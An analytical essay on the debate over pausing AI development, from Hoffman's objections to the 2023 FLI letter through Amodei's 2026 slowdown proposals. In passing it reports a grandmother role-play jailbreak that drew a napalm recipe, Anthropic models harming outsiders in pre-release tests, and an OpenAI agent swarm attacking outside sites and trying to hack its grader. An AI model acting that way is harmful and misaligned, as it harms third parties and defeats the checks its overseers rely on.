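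Hoffman said in 2023 that developers learn about tricks for getting around a system's refusals by deploying it, and cannot learn all of them in advance. His best example was one that Greenberg had come across. ChatGPT refused to give someone a recipe for napalm, but provided it when the person asked it to play a grandmother who used to read such recipes at bedtime.

Hoffman added that they might have caught that one, and Anthropic's researchers had. Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that in informal tests inside the company they could get harmful replies from their RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character. So a lab can discover a whole class of faults without releasing anything. But a version of the trick still worked on ChatGPT months after its release, and a few hundred testers will never be as inventive as millions of users. Hoffman is probably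 right that some faults only appear in use.

A pause would not necessarily have stopped the learning. Greenberg had suggested to Hoffman that the signatories wanted to pause deployment and let research continue, which was nearly the reverse of what they had asked for. Hoffman knew that the pause was on research, but said that research and deployment were not as separable as people think. Even so, users could have kept finding faults in GPT-4, which was only two weeks old when the letter appeared.

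The same is true of institutions. Hoffman said that people do not learn to use a technology by "stopping and then getting everything ready before the next step". He suggested that a teacher could hand out eight ChatGPT essays, call them D-plus work, and ask the class to use ChatGPT to do better. That teacher needed access to a good chatbot and time to adjust, and a newer model every few months might well have made the job harder.

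The car comparison also depends on the kind of mistake one expects. A crash is terrible for the people in it, but everyone can see that it happened, and others can design a better car. Even so, the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the first Model T.

FLI, however, was worried about mistakes that a developer could not fix in the next version. The letter's signatories asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In its FAQ, FLI extended the warning to "even developing" systems that may be uncontrollable, so it thought the danger could begin before release. If FLI is right, iterative deployment is inadequate for such systems, even if it works well for chatbots.

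The 2026 incidents lend some support to each side. Models affected outsiders during tests that Anthropic ran before release, so waiting until release to look for faults would have been too late. But the damage was limited, and Anthropic told the affected parties, built new tests and added monitors that can block such actions as they happen. Hoffman says learning should work this way, but it depends on someone noticing the fault, and one incident from January went unnoticed until August.

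The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which FLI cited as a precedent, is an example of writing the rules before resuming the work. Biologists called a halt in July 1974 that lasted about seven months, until they met the following February. They agreed to match containment to the estimated danger of each experiment, and later relaxed the rules as experience reassured them. FLI says the episode led to "huge progress in biotechnology", but that progress might have come anyway.

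Asilomar suggests a compromise between Hoffman and FLI, because the biologists learned by doing, but under containment rules they had agreed on in advance. This worked partly because they could sort experiments by likely danger. Nobody in 2023 could reliably predict how dangerous an unbuilt language model would be, and in 2026 Anthropic had trouble judging even finished models. Its pre-release tests did not reveal how severely misaligned Mythos 5 was.

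Hoffman draws the opposite lesson from this uncertainty. *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year* (Lichtenberg, 7 December 2026) quotes him as saying, "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities." Asked about 2029, he said it would be "chaotic". To counter the cyberattacks he expects, he proposed putting more computing power and more work into defence.

Hoffman is right that waiting alone does not improve forecasts, but the signatories wanted researchers to use the time, and better tests would help them predict what models will do. Anthropic says that building tests that show how a model will behave in real use is still an open research problem, and gives this as one reason to pace AI development. Hoffman would have to show that researchers learn more about the next model by building it than by spending the same months studying the current one. That must be true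 for some faults, but it was not true for the faults in Anthropic's training tasks.

### What does a month of delay cost?

Hoffman's third argument is the easiest to sympathise with. He told Greenberg that there was already a "line of sight" to a medical assistant and a tutor on every smartphone, for billions of people who have no doctor or have poor schools. He said every month of delay means lower quality of life and more suffering.

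A pause would have delayed much less than this suggests, because developers could have built tutors and medical assistants on GPT-4 throughout the six months. They could also have built cheaper models as capable as GPT-4, which would have helped people who could not afford it. Hoffman said that AI already read X-rays with fewer errors than the average radiologist, and the pause would not have taken any such system away.

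A pause would still have had a downside. A medical assistant has to be reliable, and GPT-4 made things up. If the next model made fewer mistakes, some people would have received worse advice for six months longer, and some of them might have died. But the same reasoning applies to every safety check that takes time, including drug trials and the tests Hoffman wanted developers to run. Whether a delay is justified depends on how much it improves safety.

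A simple calculation gives an idea of the price. Suppose AI's benefits arrive at a steady rate for *T* years, and a catastrophe would wipe out all of them before they began. Let *p* be the chance of that catastrophe without a pause, and *r* the amount by which a six-month pause reduces it. Without the pause, the expected benefit is (1 − *p*) × *T* years' worth. With it, the expected benefit is (1 − *p* + *r*) × (*T* − 0.5). The pause comes out ahead when

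*r* > 0.5 × (1 − *p*) / (*T* − 0.5)

which is close to 0.5/*T* when *p* is small and *T* is much longer than six months. For 50 years of benefits, the pause has to cut the risk by about one percentage point.

This assumes the pause delays every benefit of AI. If it delays only a share of them, because existing systems stay in use, the threshold falls in proportion. The last column of the table assumes a share of one fifth, which is a guess.

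| Years of benefits at stake | Cut in risk needed if the pause delays all benefits | Cut needed if it delays one fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 percentage points | 1 point |
| 25 | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 50 | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |

The calculation counts only the loss of AI's benefits. A catastrophe that killed people would be far worse, so a smaller cut in risk would be enough to justify the delay. The calculation also treats a year of benefits in 2070 as equal to a year in 2023, though benefits in 2070 may come too late for someone who was ill in 2023. A person who gives more weight to people alive now will want a larger cut in risk before accepting the delay.

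Greenberg had asked Hoffman about a 10% chance of disaster. If that figure were right and the pause delayed all of 50 years of benefits, lowering the risk to about 9% would make up for the delay. If the chance were 1%, the pause would have to eliminate the risk entirely just to make up for the delay. On the one-fifth assumption, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.8% would be enough.

Hoffman was suspicious of such numbers, though he would have refused even the 1% risk if he believed the figure. He told a story about physicists who warned President Truman of a 1% chance that the atomic bomb would melt the Earth's crust. He guessed that Truman thought they had picked 1% because "it sounds like a coherent number". The same suspicion applies to *r*, since nobody had measured how much risk six months of safety research would remove.

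Hoffman also thought that *r* was negative. If larger models are safer and careless developers ignore a pause, a pause raises the risk, and no value of *T* can justify it. Someone who thinks six months of work on training and tests would have reduced the risk even slightly can reach the opposite conclusion with the same *p* and *T*.

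## Was the letter an empty gesture, and what came of it?

No lab paused, which Hoffman thought was predictable, so nobody found out what a pause would have done. By September 2023 he was criticising the letter's organisers as well as their proposal. He scoffed at the idea that a letter could stop everyone, and told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and claiming that only they truly cared about humanity, which he said "hurts the cause".

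The charges of naivety and signing for show don't fit together very well, because it is naive to expect a letter to stop every lab, but someone who signs for show doesn't much mind whether any lab stops. The many signatories probably included some of each.

Hoffman may have been reacting to the letter's tone. The signatories asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilization, which makes anyone who disagrees sound reckless. But they did not say that only the letter's supporters cared about humanity, and Tegmark credited the heads of the AI companies with the best intentions.

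Hoffman replied that the pause itself was "anti-humanist". Prakash quotes him as saying that its supporters "think it's from a human side", but he believed they were making a mistake. His reason was his usual argument about bad actors, so "anti-humanist" puts a moral label on arguments he was already making and adds no evidence for them. By using it, he also treated the signatories roughly as he had accused them of treating him.

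The claim that the letter hurt the cause is easier to test. Hoffman thought the authors had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. But two months after the letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction-risk statement. The statement was not FLI's, so their signatures are weak evidence that FLI was still in favour with developers. However, developers were clearly still willing to join publicly with people who worried about AI.

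### Who stood to gain?

Hoffman and others also accused Musk of wanting to slow AI down so that his own companies could catch up (McDade, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman says he is 'beating the positive drum'*). The timing seems to support the accusation. Musk incorporated his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced it in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. The letter allowed labs behind GPT-4 to keep training until they matched it, so a six-month pause would have held OpenAI in place while xAI got started, without Musk having to break the pause.

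But Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, and he gave FLI $10 million for safety research in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. McDade quotes Hoffman as saying that Musk "very genuinely cares very deeply about humanity" but tends to believe that he himself is the person who can make things happen. Someone like that could sincerely want his rivals to stop and also want to build the technology himself, which seems a better explanation than pure opportunism.

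Hoffman's suspicion cannot apply to Bengio and Russell, who were university professors with no chatbot to sell, and it doesn't explain why Wozniak or Harari signed. It might apply to Mostaque, whose company released its own small language models that April.

Hoffman had ties to OpenAI and Microsoft, and McDade reports that Hoffman's firm, Greylock, had also invested in dozens of AI companies. About a year before the interview, after seeing what an early version of ChatGPT could do, Hoffman decided to concentrate on investing in AI, talking to politicians about it and educating the public. His investments and his advocacy came from the same conviction, so it is hard to say that one motivated the other. But if Musk's interests are a reason to discount his support for the pause, the same reasoning applies to Hoffman's opposition.

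Hoffman's and Musk's motives can't show whether a pause was a good idea. Experiments can test whether larger models are easier to align. Anyone can read the results, and Hoffman's shares don't affect them. Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for something, as they partly did with Hoffman's assurance that the leading labs had "very deep safety concerns." They also matter more for a signature, which tells the reader only that the signatory agrees. An open letter relies on signatures much more than an essay does, and it is fair to give Musk's less weight, though the letter had tens of thousands of others.

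### What the organisers said six months later

The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reported that by the autumn of 2023 the letter had led to no serious plans for a pause. Google was preparing its Gemini model, and OpenAI was adding vision to GPT-4 and had just introduced a new image generator.

Tegmark did not consider this a failure. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he told Albergotti (2023) in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said his key goal had been to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, because many people were worried but feared being called Luddites. He also said the companies were caught in a "race to the bottom", and FLI had hoped a shared commitment would free them from it.

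This sounds a lot like an admission. Hoffman had called the letter a gesture, and one of its authors was now saying that he had publicly demanded something he did not expect to get. But a gesture can be useful. If hundreds of researchers are worried and each believes that hardly anyone else is, they can learn otherwise from a long list of names, whether or not a lab stops training. The trouble with this defence is that almost any amount of publicity would count as success.

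Tegmark cited several signs that the letter had worked: Senate hearings, politicians who now felt comfortable asking about AI risk, and a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Axios added the safety commitments the White House had obtained from technology companies, and regulators in Europe and China hurrying to finish their rules.

Aguirre was less satisfied. He told Axios that the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task" and that the British government's summit in November was now the best chance of "slowing down" AI, a vaguer goal than a six-month pause. He also hoped that Congress would pass a law in 2024, but it did not. At the summit, 28 countries, including China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but nobody there agreed to slow down. Britain also set up the institute that tested Claude Mythos 5 three years later.

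All of this followed the letter, but much of it would probably have happened anyway. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT already had a huge number of users, and GPT-4 alone might have led to Senate hearings. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which also made headlines. A poll taken after all these events cannot separate their effects.

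A few later events are linked to the letter more directly. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a reply to FLI's letter. They thought some of the letter's claims were alarmist, but they agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and called for a world summit. Pollsters presumably asked about a pause because the letter had made it a public question. The letter very likely changed what people discussed and may have brought some political action forward, but there is no evidence that it delayed any model.

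### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI's next big letter, in October 2025, was shorter and went further. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". By the time the Center for AI Safety described the letter in its newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. In a poll released with the letter, about two-thirds of American adults agreed that nobody should create superintelligence at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

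The 2023 letter gave a date for stopping, a rough technical threshold and a minimum length for the pause. The 2025 statement had none of these, and the policy analyst Dean Ball and others complained that it did not explain how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Tegmark's defence of the 2023 letter was similar, but the argument suits the 2025 statement better because the 2025 signatories did not ask anyone to act "immediately".

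Hoffman, who called pause letters "frankly dumb" that autumn, was not persuaded.

### The labs call for a slowdown

The next call to slow down came from inside the industry. On 12 September 2026, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and that Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

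Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been doing so much of the work of building the next AI that progress had sped up drastically. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The attacks were unrelated to the agents' task, and the agents also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

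Amodei still wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is quite different from Hoffman's. It is a good argument against spending the six months only on alignment research, but it is less convincing against the rest of the letter's proposals. Governments could have licensed auditors and set up regulators before the models became dangerous, and Amodei was now asking for much the same institutions to be set up quickly.

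Musk's old motive of catching up cannot explain this call, because Amodei and Altman already ran two of the leading companies. Leaders can have a different motive, since a coordinated slowdown might protect their position. Amodei said that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But he gives his reasons in the essay, and people can check them, as they can check Hoffman's.

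The 2023 letter does not seem to have caused the change of mood. Amodei links to it only to explain why he disagreed with it, and both reasons he gives for the change are events of 2026.

### A six-week delay

Amodei went further at the end of November, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

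The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, was less impressed. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group estimates, using its model, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both men could be right, because Amodei was talking about how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, and Lifland about when dangerous AI arrives.

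Lifland expects more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

These estimates complicate both sides' arguments in 2023. The signatories also wanted to stop only the biggest training runs and let other research go on, so a six-month pause might have delayed more dangerous systems by much less than six months. By the same reasoning, the patients and pupils in Hoffman's argument would have lost less than six months of progress. The exact ratio does not carry over, because the 2023 pause would have covered every leading lab, lasted at least four times as long, and come when progress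 depended more on scale.

### The two proposals compared

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed principles for a law. The table compares Amodei's two essays with the 2023 letter.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Amodei's proposals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops? | Every lab training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nobody stops entirely. Leading companies in democracies slow down together, and other countries join if possible |
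| For how long? | At least six months | No fixed end. New models wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a regulator decides, before helping to build their successors |
| Who checks? | Outside experts audit the new safety protocols. The pause must be "verifiable", but the letter names no inspector | Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and government agencies or licensed testers examine the models |
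| What if a company refuses? | Governments impose a moratorium | Under a new law, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk |

The third row shows the biggest practical difference. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has begun working with them. 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese report of a television interview, quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators could tell companies how fast they can keep up, which could help set the speed limit. In 2023 no outsider had that sort of access, so a lab's claim to have paused would have been hard to check.

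Both rely on governments to deal with a company that won't cooperate, and in both cases the government did not yet have the necessary law. Amodei also insists that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues instead want to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks fail.

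### What changed in Hoffman's position

Four days after Amodei's first essay, Hoffman published his own. He called the proposal "a serious attempt to reconcile technological leadership with safety" and described Altman's support as a step in the right direction. "I applaud these ideas," he wrote. He also said there was "genuine existential risk" and that it was complicated.

The same week, he told the Washington Post that he wanted a pragmatic middle way and that the views of both camps worried him. ПРАЙМ's *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the interview, reports that he wanted government and industry to bring people the benefits of AI now rather than a generation later. One idea was a free AI assistant to help Americans with health, education and law. He accepted that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks and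 biological weapons, but pointed out that it could also strengthen cyberdefence and speed up vaccines.

Much of this matches Hoffman's position in 2023. The free assistant resembles the tutor and doctor he wanted on every smartphone, and he objects that Amodei's plan does not settle how benefits will reach ordinary people. He had already granted in 2023 that AI could be an existential risk. He still rejects an absolute moratorium, though he now puts more weight on China.

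Hoffman's attitude to speed has changed more. In 2023 he called himself an accelerationist and warned officials against talk of slowing down, but he now applauds a plan to slow the most powerful models.

He could do this without giving up his argument about careful developers, because Amodei's plan lets training continue and leaves the bigger sacrifices until companies can make them together with government support. The plan is harder to reconcile with Hoffman's claim on CNBC that slowing down would make AI less safe, since Amodei wants to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Hoffman has not fully dropped that older view, and in December 2026, as Lichtenberg reported, he still did not want anyone to slow down.

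Perhaps he will accept a slower pace when the leading developers choose it but dislikes it when outsiders demand it. That would match his long-standing preference for letting careful builders set the standards. It would also match his investments, since by June 2026 he had a stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*). The people asking for a slowdown in 2023 were mostly critics of the companies he backed, but in 2026 they included the heads of two of those companies.
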